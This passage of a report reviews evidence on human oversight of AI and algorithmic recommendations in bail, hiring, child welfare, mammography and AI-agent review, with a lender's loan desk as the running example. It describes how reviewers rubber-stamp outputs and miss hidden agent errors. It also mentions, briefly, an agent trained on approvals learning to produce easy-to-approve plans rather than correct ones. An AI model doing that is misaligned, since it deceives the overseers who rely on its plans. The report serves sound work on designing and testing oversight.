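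Evidence that a system is accurate can also mislead reviewers. The 96% figure and the ten right suggestions both gave people a reason to rely on a system that then made mistakes. Reviewers should still be told the accuracy figure, because they need it to decide when to override. But a validation figure describes only the cases in the test, so someone has to keep checking that it still holds. Schlicker and colleagues suggest giving much of that job to hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases at once. A loan officer who handles 250 files a week sees too few errors of any one kind to notice most changes in accuracy.

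Finally, a reviewer may miss something because the AI has not pointed it out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the same danger could arise at any lender whose software highlights suspicious documents. Its officers might correctly dismiss every false warning and still pay less attention to a forged payslip that the software has left unmarked. A test of their catch rate therefore needs to include both false warnings and problems the software has missed.

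## Reading the record of overrides in courts, hiring, child welfare and screening

Several teams have found ways to judge reviewers' real decisions about bail, hiring, child protection and cancer screening. Mistakes in these decisions have real consequences, but nobody knows the right answers in advance, as researchers do when they plant errors in an experiment, and some answers are never discovered. The systems the teams studied date from 2022 or earlier, and most are simple scoring tools. Newer systems may make fewer or different mistakes.

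### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

Courts can't observe whether someone they jailed would have missed a court date if released, just as lenders can't observe whether an applicant they refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Counting misconduct only among the people a judge releases doesn't solve it, since the judge chose them partly because they seemed safe.

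Missing outcomes can make a study's results too uncertain to be useful. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tried to estimate what share of bail judges did worse than a risk algorithm. The estimate ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on whether they assumed that none or all of the detained defendants would have misbehaved if released.

One solution is to randomise whether the reviewer sees the recommendation. Suppose a lender does this for two groups of 1,000 applications:

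| | Officers without the recommendation | Officers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 760 | 775 |
| Approved and defaulted | 40 | 35 |
| Refused | 200 | 190 |

Random assignment gives both groups, on average, the same number of applicants who would repay. Call this number *G*. Officers without the recommendation wrongly refused *G* − 760 of them and officers with it wrongly refused *G* − 775, so the recommendation prevented 15 wrong refusals, whatever *G* is. It also prevented five bad approvals, which makes 20 fewer mistakes. The lender can calculate this difference even though it doesn't know how many mistakes either group made. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that this method works in general, provided that the recommendation affects outcomes only through the reviewer's decision.

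The method can't give an exact comparison with the AI alone, because the AI would have approved some applicants whom the officers refused. The researchers instead calculate the best and worst results consistent with the data. This range is narrower when the reviewer and the AI agree more often.

Another solution uses differences between reviewers. If a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, each judge gets a similar mix of defendants, so a judge who released everybody would reveal the misconduct rate of the whole group. Angelova and colleagues estimated that rate without such a judge. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, drew a line through the points, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%, which was 14.7%. Repeating this for defendants below a given risk score estimates what the misconduct rate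 would have been if the algorithm had released exactly those people.

### Overrides that made decisions worse on average

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. The risk tool was a points system based on facts such as age and earlier convictions. It recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest score for new crime. The judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release.

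A judge may override a tool because they want to release more people, even if they accept its assessment of who is risky. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many people would have missed court or been arrested again if the judge had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

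On average, the misconduct rate among the people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random. The 69% estimate is much less certain, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 41% to 97%.

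The other 10% of judges, about six people, did better than the algorithm. This was probably not just luck, because judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64. Skilled and unskilled judges had similar experience and overrode the tool about equally often. Judges who had worked in law enforcement were less likely to be in the skilled group, and no other characteristic clearly predicted performance.

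The judges' use of information outside the algorithm seems to explain more. In a survey, the skilled judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the less skilled judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The researchers describe this evidence as suggestive.

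The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crime, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. This suggests that the judges weren't pursuing a different goal, such as preventing violence rather than missed court dates. A better reason for caution is that these judges could find out less than, for example, a loan officer who can telephone an employer. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing and typically asked the defendant nothing. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes.

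Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar pattern among recruiters. Fifteen firms had introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred. The researchers measured the quality of hires mainly by how long they stayed, because the firms spent weeks training new hires and half of those who had left did so within 99 days.

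Introducing the test lengthened the average stay of new hires by about 25%, so recruiters did better with it than without it. The researchers then counted how often each of 445 recruiters made an exception, meaning that they hired a lower-rated applicant while passing over a higher-rated one. Recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. A one-standard-deviation increase in the exception rate was associated with a stay about 6% shorter, even among recruiters at the same location with similar applicants.

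Hiring also has a selective labels problem, because nobody knows how long a rejected applicant would have stayed in the job. Hoffman and colleagues partly addressed this by studying applicants whom a recruiter passed over one month but hired later. Compared with the red-rated applicants hired ahead of them, green-rated applicants stayed about 14% longer and yellow-rated applicants about 12% longer. Green-rated applicants also stayed 4% longer than the yellow-rated applicants hired ahead of them, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out the possibility of no difference.

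The firms' records didn't include job offers, so in some apparent exceptions the recruiter may have hired a yellow applicant only after every green one had declined. The result held when the researchers kept only groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where that is less likely to have happened. They also found no sign that exceptions led to faster workers, although they had output figures for only about a quarter of hires.

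Neither study implies that every override was bad. In the hiring study, recruiters who made many exceptions did worse than those who made few, but some of their exceptions may still have been well judged. The bail study gives a lender reason to find out which officers make good overrides before restricting every officer. That may be hard, because even with hundreds of cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues found most individual estimates too imprecise to show reliably how good a particular judge was.

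### Overrides that corrected a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to a natural test of whether people correct a tool's errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied workers who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that combined hundreds of facts from public records into a risk score from 1 to 20. The fault sometimes made the tool miscalculate its inputs and show the wrong score, though most of the errors were small.

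The researchers later calculated the score the tool should have shown. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. The findings of the investigations tended to support these choices. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

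Workers did less well when the score was too high. The tool marked the calls it rated riskiest as "mandatory" investigations, which a worker could drop only with a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated 66% of all calls with this mark and 57% of those marked by mistake, so they were more likely to override wrong marks but still followed most of them. For scores below the top range, there was no similarly clear sign that workers corrected overestimates.

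The workers did take the tool into account. After its introduction, they still investigated around 45% of calls, but more of the high-risk ones and fewer of the low-risk ones. The study suggests they could still override the tool because they heard the call themselves, could look up the original records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Workers hired later might not have that experience.

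This is good evidence that the workers used other information, but weaker evidence that they noticed errors. A worker who gave the score only moderate weight would also investigate more of the underestimated calls, because those families' records and circumstances looked more worrying. The study also compares the workers' decisions mainly with the tool's corrected score, which is not ground truth. It shows that people can limit the damage when a system malfunctions, but not that they improve on one that works properly.

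The fault was also easier to catch because the correct facts were still in the records. At the loan desk, a similar fault would be a model reading an applicant's income as zero when the payslip is in the file. A loan officer would catch that much more easily than a forged payslip.

### Recommendations that changed few decisions

The recommendations in the randomised bail study in Dane County made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy, partly because they changed so few decisions. The researchers recorded the recommendation in every case, including those where the judge didn't see it:

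| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points. The researchers also found no clear evidence that it helped the judge choose the right cases to override.

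In this study the recommendations tended to do worse than the judge, while in the mid-Atlantic city most judges did worse than the algorithm. The results are less contradictory than they look because the Dane County tool was stricter than the judge. In the cases where the judge decided alone, the tool recommended cash bail for 36.5% of people and the judge imposed it on 25.2%. Most people neither missed court nor committed a new crime, so a stricter rule makes more mistakes if needless bail counts as much as a wrong release. The tool might rank people by risk quite well and still do worse than the judge because its cut-off for recommending bail was too low. Angelova and colleagues removed the difference in strictness by holding the release rate constant. A lender should likewise check whether its officers pick out bad risks better than the model or merely prefer a different approval rate.

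The Dane County results are interim and come from one county. The tool was a fixed formula using nine facts about criminal history, plus age, so the results are weak evidence of how judges would respond to a more capable system.

The design may also hide some of the effect, because the same judge saw the recommendation in some cases and not in others. If the judge learned something from the tool and applied it in the other cases, the two groups would look too similar. An earlier analysis of the trial found no sign of this, but Wang and Baiocchi (2026) say in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that its test may have been too weak to detect it. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 examined how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. Reviewers may grow more careless or learn when to trust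 the system, and a single average can't distinguish a steady effect from an early gain that later disappears.

Other evidence from courts is mixed. *Man and machine* concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Both findings can be true if most cases are not marginal. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who followed it is easier to defend if something goes wrong. If so, people may follow a recommendation without learning anything from it.

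### Fewer human readings in breast screening

The best field evidence on a redesigned review step comes from a Swedish trial called Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to a new arrangement in which an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

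Mistakes are easier to study in screening than in lending or bail. Cancers that radiologists miss often cause symptoms before the next screening, which reveals the error. Doctors call these interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported them in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The raw counts and false-positive rates come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

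| | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| False positives | 1.4% | 1.5% |

An interim analysis had found that the new arrangement reduced readings by 44%. Screening therefore detected more cancers, with much less work for radiologists and almost no increase in false alarms.

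The trial was designed to show that the new arrangement would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and it met that standard. It did not establish a reduction, because the confidence interval for the 12% fall emphasised in news reports runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, also describes the fall as non-significant.

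The increase in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant (*p* = 0.031). Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared in that group over the next two years. Two random groups of this size should have had similar numbers of cancers to begin with, so many of the extra ones must be cancers that would otherwise have come to light after more than two years, or never. The panel notes that most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and considers this a sign of real benefit. Results from later screening rounds should show how many of them the usual double reading would have found next time.

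MASAI tested augmentation by comparing radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. No group had its mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial can't show how much the remaining radiologist contributes. It also changed the number of readers and gave them highlighted images at the same time, so it can't separate the effects of the two changes. The trial used one AI system, and the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

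That system was Transpara 1.7. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of Norwegian mammograms, this version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and a later version to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, about one in eight of those cancers would have had only one reader with the older version, and about one in fifteen with the newer one. A software update can change how much human review the riskiest cases receive, even if the hospital doesn't change its procedure.

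Few medical AI systems have been tested this way. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for evidence on every AI device the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions.

There may be even less information about what happens to oversight after a hospital starts using a system. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a short blog post, summarises second-hand a review in which none of 12 studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight. Hospitals may have had procedures that the studies didn't mention, so this doesn't show that oversight ends once the software goes live, as the post infers.

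### What an override rate means

The override rates in these studies don't measure how good the reviewers' judgement was. Such rates are attractive because an organisation can calculate them without waiting for outcomes.

| Setting | What the rate counts | Rate | Evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city | Decisions against the recommendation | 18% | Most judges did worse than the algorithm |
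| Bail, Dane County | Decisions against a recommendation that the judge saw | 24.5% | The judge tended to do better than the recommendations |
| Hiring | Exceptions as a share of the most that were possible | 22% | More exceptions went with shorter stays |
| Child welfare | Calls not investigated despite a "mandatory" mark | 34% | Workers overrode wrong marks more often than marks in general |

These percentages measure different things. Suppose a recruiter hires three greens and one yellow from five green and five yellow applicants. One of the four hires, or 25%, is an exception in the ordinary sense. Hoffman and colleagues would count two violations, because the recruiter chose the yellow applicant over two unhired greens. The maximum is 20, which would require hiring four yellows and no greens, so the exception rate by their method is 10%.

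Even among people doing the same job, the same override rate can accompany opposite effects on accuracy. Loan officers who correct 90% of the AI's errors and overturn only 0.9% of its right answers would make about 54 overrides per 1,000 applications, as many as the officers in the earlier example. But they would raise accuracy to 98.6%, whereas the earlier officers lowered it.

A change in the override rate can be just as uninformative. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants shortly before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. Similarly, if a lender's officers follow the model more often after a management campaign, that alone is no reason to think their decisions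 have improved.

A low override rate does not prove rubber-stamping either, since a careful reviewer should rarely override an accurate system. Interpreting the rate requires knowing how often the reviewer would have disagreed without seeing the recommendation. The Dane County trial provides this figure. The judge agreed with the recommendation 75.5% of the time after seeing it and 69.9% of the time without seeing it, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. If a lender's officers disagreed with the model on 10% of files when they worked alone and on 0.2% when they saw its answer, the recommendation would be determining almost all of their decisions, whether or not it improved them.

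Another clue is how reviewers respond when the system changes but the cases don't. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines a tool that advised US immigration officers whether to detain people. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release, so it recommended detention much more often. The probability that an officer would override a recommendation to detain rose only slightly, when it should have risen far more if officers were judging each case independently. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release. The nearly stable override rate is a bad sign here, because it means that people's chances of release depended heavily on a change in the software.

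Many organisations could make the same check by comparing their records of decisions from before and after a model update, provided they keep those records. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (2026) reviewed 50 studies of clinical AI, and only four documented how often staff overrode the system's alerts, with rates from 12% to 38%.

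## Choosing how the review is set up: order, information, incentives and workload

The lender can change when its loan officers see the AI recommendation, what they see with it and how long they have to decide, without replacing the model or the officers. There is plenty of advice on how to do this but much less evidence, and most of the evidence comes from experiments rather than from working organisations.

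### Judging before seeing the AI output

Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent anchoring, in which a reviewer who has already seen the AI output "approve" looks mainly for reasons to approve. One example is having reviewers record a judgement before they see the output.

The best-known test of this method in AI research is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with 199 people. It compared ordinary AI explanations with three forcing designs, which made people decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, wait for it, or ask for it. The forcing designs made people less likely to accept wrong recommendations, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

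Later tests have been less encouraging. In the heart-sound experiment, judging first did not make physicians more accurate overall. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists made a diagnosis before reviewing an AI's suggestions, while other doctors saw the AI's input as they reasoned. Both groups did much better than doctors without AI, and the doctors who saw the input earlier did as well as those who judged first, or in some cases better. With so few doctors, the comparison could easily miss a modest benefit from judging first.

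A reviewer's first judgement can help only if it is sometimes right when the AI is wrong, and if the reviewer then sticks to it. A loan officer who does not recognise a forged payslip will approve the loan both before and after seeing the AI's recommendation.

Recording a first judgement also creates an audit trail, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. That trail would help the lender interpret its officers' override rate.

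Having reviewers assess a case before they see the AI's output may also protect them in court. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a study in which 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that an AI system had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan once, knowing about the flag, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the study is not evidence that this order improves decisions.

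### Explanations, confidence scores and evidence

Jain and colleagues varied what people saw as they judged whether sentences were accurate, to find out which parts of an AI's explanation help people and which merely persuade them. The table gives results for the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
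|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than without help |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence score | 84% | Significantly worse than without help |

Of the nine kinds of help tested, only showing the evidence without a verdict significantly improved accuracy across all 280 sentences. The fuller displays helped people more when the AI was right, but also led them to make more mistakes when it was wrong. Showing two AI arguments for opposite verdicts made no significant difference in either case.

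The AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so its mistakes had a large effect on the results. At the loan desk, where the AI is right 95% of the time, a persuasive display might raise officers' overall accuracy, but they would catch fewer of the AI's errors. A lender that employs officers to catch errors should therefore prefer to show them evidence they can check.

Showing people the AI's confidence score did not solve the problem, even though the scores were fairly accurate. When the AI's verdict was wrong, people who saw only the verdict and a score still did worse than unaided people. The scores were more useful for deciding which sentences to give to people.

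The best display also changed as people gained experience. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. By then, showing raters evidence no longer helped significantly on the difficult sentences, and adding verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate than unaided raters. A lender that tests a new screen on recent recruits should test it again once they have more practice.

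### Feedback on past decisions

Outcome feedback means telling people the right answer after they decide. Without it, an officer can't learn where the system tends to fail. According to Berger and colleagues, only 10 of the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis gave such feedback in any condition. They also cite a survey of 124 studies of people making decisions with AI, only 6 of which gave it.

In their reanalysis, combining feedback with explanations looked promising. In studies that gave explanations without feedback, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with an average Hedges' *g* of −0.31 (95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). In studies that gave both, the average was 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48). A 95% credible interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, according to the statistical model.

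This makes sense, because an officer who learns that the system was wrong about three self-employed applicants can look for what its explanations had in common. But the result with both rests on only 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned who received feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do this.

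Feedback may also change how much people rely on an AI without teaching them when to rely on it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid to use the AI on a new diagram and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. People who expected the same success rate and did not mind risk would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents, so participants reacted to the errors, but not by much. Errors on simple diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on complex ones.

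Loan officers would learn less easily from feedback than people in an experiment, because repayment results come late and only for approved loans. The lender can give them quicker feedback on facts it can verify. For example, it might call the employers of a random sample of applicants and tell officers which income figures were false.

### Pay and blame

Accepting AI advice can be the sensible choice for a reviewer even when the reviewer's own judgement would be better. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show this with a simple model. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is right and *h* the chance that the person would be right after working through the case. A right decision earns a reward *R*, a wrong one costs a penalty *F*, and working through the case costs effort *e*. Accepting the advice is worth *pR* − (1 − *p*)*F*, and working through the case is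 worth *hR* − (1 − *h*)*F* − *e*. Accepting is therefore at least as good whenever

*p* ≥ *h* − *e*/(*R* + *F*)

If *R* and *F* are five units each and the effort *e* costs one unit, an officer who would be right 90% of the time working alone (*h* = 0.9) does best to accept any recommendation with at least an 80% chance of being right. In the model, a bonus of *e*/*h*, or about 1.1 units here, for right answers that the officer works out independently removes this distortion.

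The researchers tested such bonuses with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify 30 distorted pictures. Participants saw the AI's label and its confidence, then either accepted the label or classified the picture themselves. One group received the same payment for every right answer. Another could earn a fixed bonus on any picture, and a third could earn a larger bonus, but only on pictures where the AI's confidence was low.

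| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Bonus when AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer | 6p | 3p, plus 3p if independent | 3p, plus 6p if independent and eligible |
| Accepted the AI's label directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to classify but gave the AI's label | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

People with the fixed bonus often claimed to work independently and then gave the AI's answer. Some may have agreed with it, but several said they did this for the money. The targeted bonus worked better, especially on pictures that people usually classify better than the AI. Accuracy on those pictures was 57.3%, compared with 49.9% without a bonus. The targeted bonus also increased mental effort, and people finished fewer pictures.

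The changes in behaviour are large and convincing, but the gain in accuracy is not. The reported effect size implies that individual accuracy varied by about 11 percentage points. A one-point difference between two groups of 60 people would then have a margin of error of about four points. The gain could therefore easily be due to chance, although the researchers report it as highly significant.

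Copying would also be easy at a loan desk that paid for independent work. A safer first step is to remove targets that penalise careful review, which Mitchell and colleagues also recommend.

Fear of blame can have the same effect as badly designed pay. *Docs' AI risk* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports research with mock juries in which doctors who disagreed with AI appeared more likely to lose a malpractice case. Earlier research described by AJMC found that mock jurors were less likely to fault a radiologist for a wrong reading if the AI had reached the same conclusion. Doctors who mainly want to avoid losing a lawsuit would therefore have a reason to agree with the AI even when they doubt it. But these studies tested jurors' reactions to invented cases and did not measure whether doctors override the AI less often.

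Legal protection could reduce the problem or make it worse. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield physicians from liability when AI products injure patients. If such a law protected doctors who followed wrong advice but not those who reasonably rejected advice that proved right, it would give doctors another reason to agree with the AI. A lender can avoid this in its own rules by promising that a reasonable, documented override will not count against a loan officer, whatever happens to the loan.

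### Sending each case to a person or to the AI

A lender could let the model decide some applications and have officers decide the rest without seeing its output, instead of having an officer review every recommendation. The best evidence for dividing work this way comes from radiology. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. Each radiologist worked in four setups, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers scored the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, because most of the medical conditions being assessed have no definitive test.

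The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure but made confident ones less accurate. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

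Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated the two as independent evidence even though both came partly from the same image.

An invented example shows why the overlap matters. Suppose that half of a group of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on one patient's X-ray and puts the chance at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and the AI's estimate is also 80%. If the two estimates were based on separate evidence, their odds would multiply to 16 to 1, or a 94% chance. But if both were based on the same shadow, the AI has added nothing and the chance is still 80%, so a radiologist who ignores the overlap will be too sure. In the researchers' model, ignoring the overlap can make the AI's help harmful, while giving the AI too little weight only reduces the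 benefit.

The researchers then calculated who should handle each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. Their best policy assigned most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist using the AI. If radiologists had combined the information correctly, the best policy would have had them use the AI much more often. Better training might therefore change which policy is best.

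*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reaches a similar result using part of the same data, with 159 radiologists and 324 X-rays. Its method chooses among the same three options for each case. When the radiologists' time was not counted, this improved the average score by 0.025 over using the best single option for every case, on a scale where 1 means complete certainty in the right answer. As their time was given more weight, the method shifted towards using the AI alone.

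Suppose the loan desk's model is right on 98% of the 850 applications where it is confident and 78% of the other 150, for a total of 950 right decisions, as before. If officers working alone would be right on 84% of those 150, having them decide those applications would raise the total to 959. Officers who review all 1,000 recommendations get about 946 right. This fits the pooled experiments, in which dividing the work was associated with better results.

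But nobody would check the 17 mistakes among the model's 850 confident decisions, and one of them might be a forged application for a large loan. The lender can reduce this risk by sending every large loan application to an officer, however confident the model is. In Britain, the 850 decisions would also count as solely automated under the ICO's draft guidance.

A rule based on average performance may also not suit every reviewer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) found that radiologists using AI to look for blood clots in the lungs in ordinary clinical work differed widely in how often they agreed with it, even after years of use. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* reports that Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar now recommend dividing the work between AI and radiologists. Rajpurkar is one of the researchers behind the chest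 X-ray experiment, so this isn't an independent endorsement.

### Workload and loss of skill

A review job can be too dull as well as too busy. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months following eight university tutors who oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors generally found this manageable but repetitive, and one called the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They also could not tell whether their comments changed anything.

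In the ninth week, the researchers changed the software so that tutors could choose which conversations to review, share interesting ones with each other and message students. They also used the tutors' earlier comments to adjust the assistant. Choosing conversations made the work more interesting, and sharing them created a sense of community. But tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered, which the researchers attribute to the lack of a continuing link between the tutors' comments and the assistant's behaviour. The study did not measure how many errors the tutors caught, so it is evidence only about motivation.

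Checking everything is especially discouraging when reviewers lack the time to do it well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's marks for 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to focus on borderline marks or the AI's known weaknesses. A lender could let its officers do the same, but it should also have them check some randomly chosen files, because officers who look only for familiar problems may miss new ones.

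Reviewers may also lose the skill their reviews depend on, as Bainbridge warned. A 2025 study at four Polish centres compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the centres introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The share that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This suggests that doctors had come to depend on the AI, but the study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. The study also measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they caught its mistakes.

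People who learn the job with AI may never acquire the skill. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) reports this concern about medical students. A lender can guard against both problems by having officers decide some ordinary applications without the model. This matters even more if the lender divides the work by the model's confidence, because officers would otherwise see only the difficult applications.

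### Overseeing AI agents

An AI agent carries out a series of actions instead of making one recommendation. At a lender, it might request documents, check them, update the file and write to the applicant. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that such systems may offer no clear decision point for a person to review. Steps that matter little individually can together do serious harm, but checking every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

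Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. People who approve a long series of requests stop reading them closely, and their own skills fade. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve instead of plans that are right.

Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on earlier research and present no new data. Much of their evidence concerns general AI use, such as writing essays with a chatbot, rather than the oversight of agents. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, while an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan the person may not have followed.

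An experiment with programmers supports part of their case. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not reveal. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 errors (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed the error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

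Seeing the agent fail made people more careful only briefly, if at all. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent did one task correctly in between. These numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Programming skill predicted whether participants caught the errors, but experience with AI agents did not. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the errors and beginners 17%.

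The catch rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen the results of their earlier work. Feedback may have helped, but so may practice, and the two effects can't be separated because every participant received the results. The session was also too short to show whether months of oversight wear people down.

The proposed remedy is to set limits before the agent starts. A lender could let an agent collect documents and draft letters but block it from sending a refusal or releasing money without an officer's approval. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend grouping related actions into one review, giving overseers regular breaks and rotating them between tasks. Approvals should be easier to take seriously when they are fewer and more important, but neither paper tests whether these measures raise the catch rate.

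### The choices compared

| Choice | Expected effect | Strength of evidence | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement before showing the AI output | Fewer wrong recommendations accepted; a record of what the reviewer thinks unaided | Mixed for accuracy | Reviewers rush the first judgement, or nearly always switch to the AI's answer |
| Show evidence without a verdict | Better decisions without more acceptance of errors | Moderate: large experiments with online raters, but the benefit faded with practice | Reviewers do no better than without the evidence |
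| Show a verdict with reasons or a confidence score | More acceptance of both right and wrong outputs | Moderate | Agreement rises and the catch rate falls |
| Give outcome feedback | Better judgement of when to rely on the AI | Weak: comparisons between studies | Reviewers override more or less often in every kind of case |
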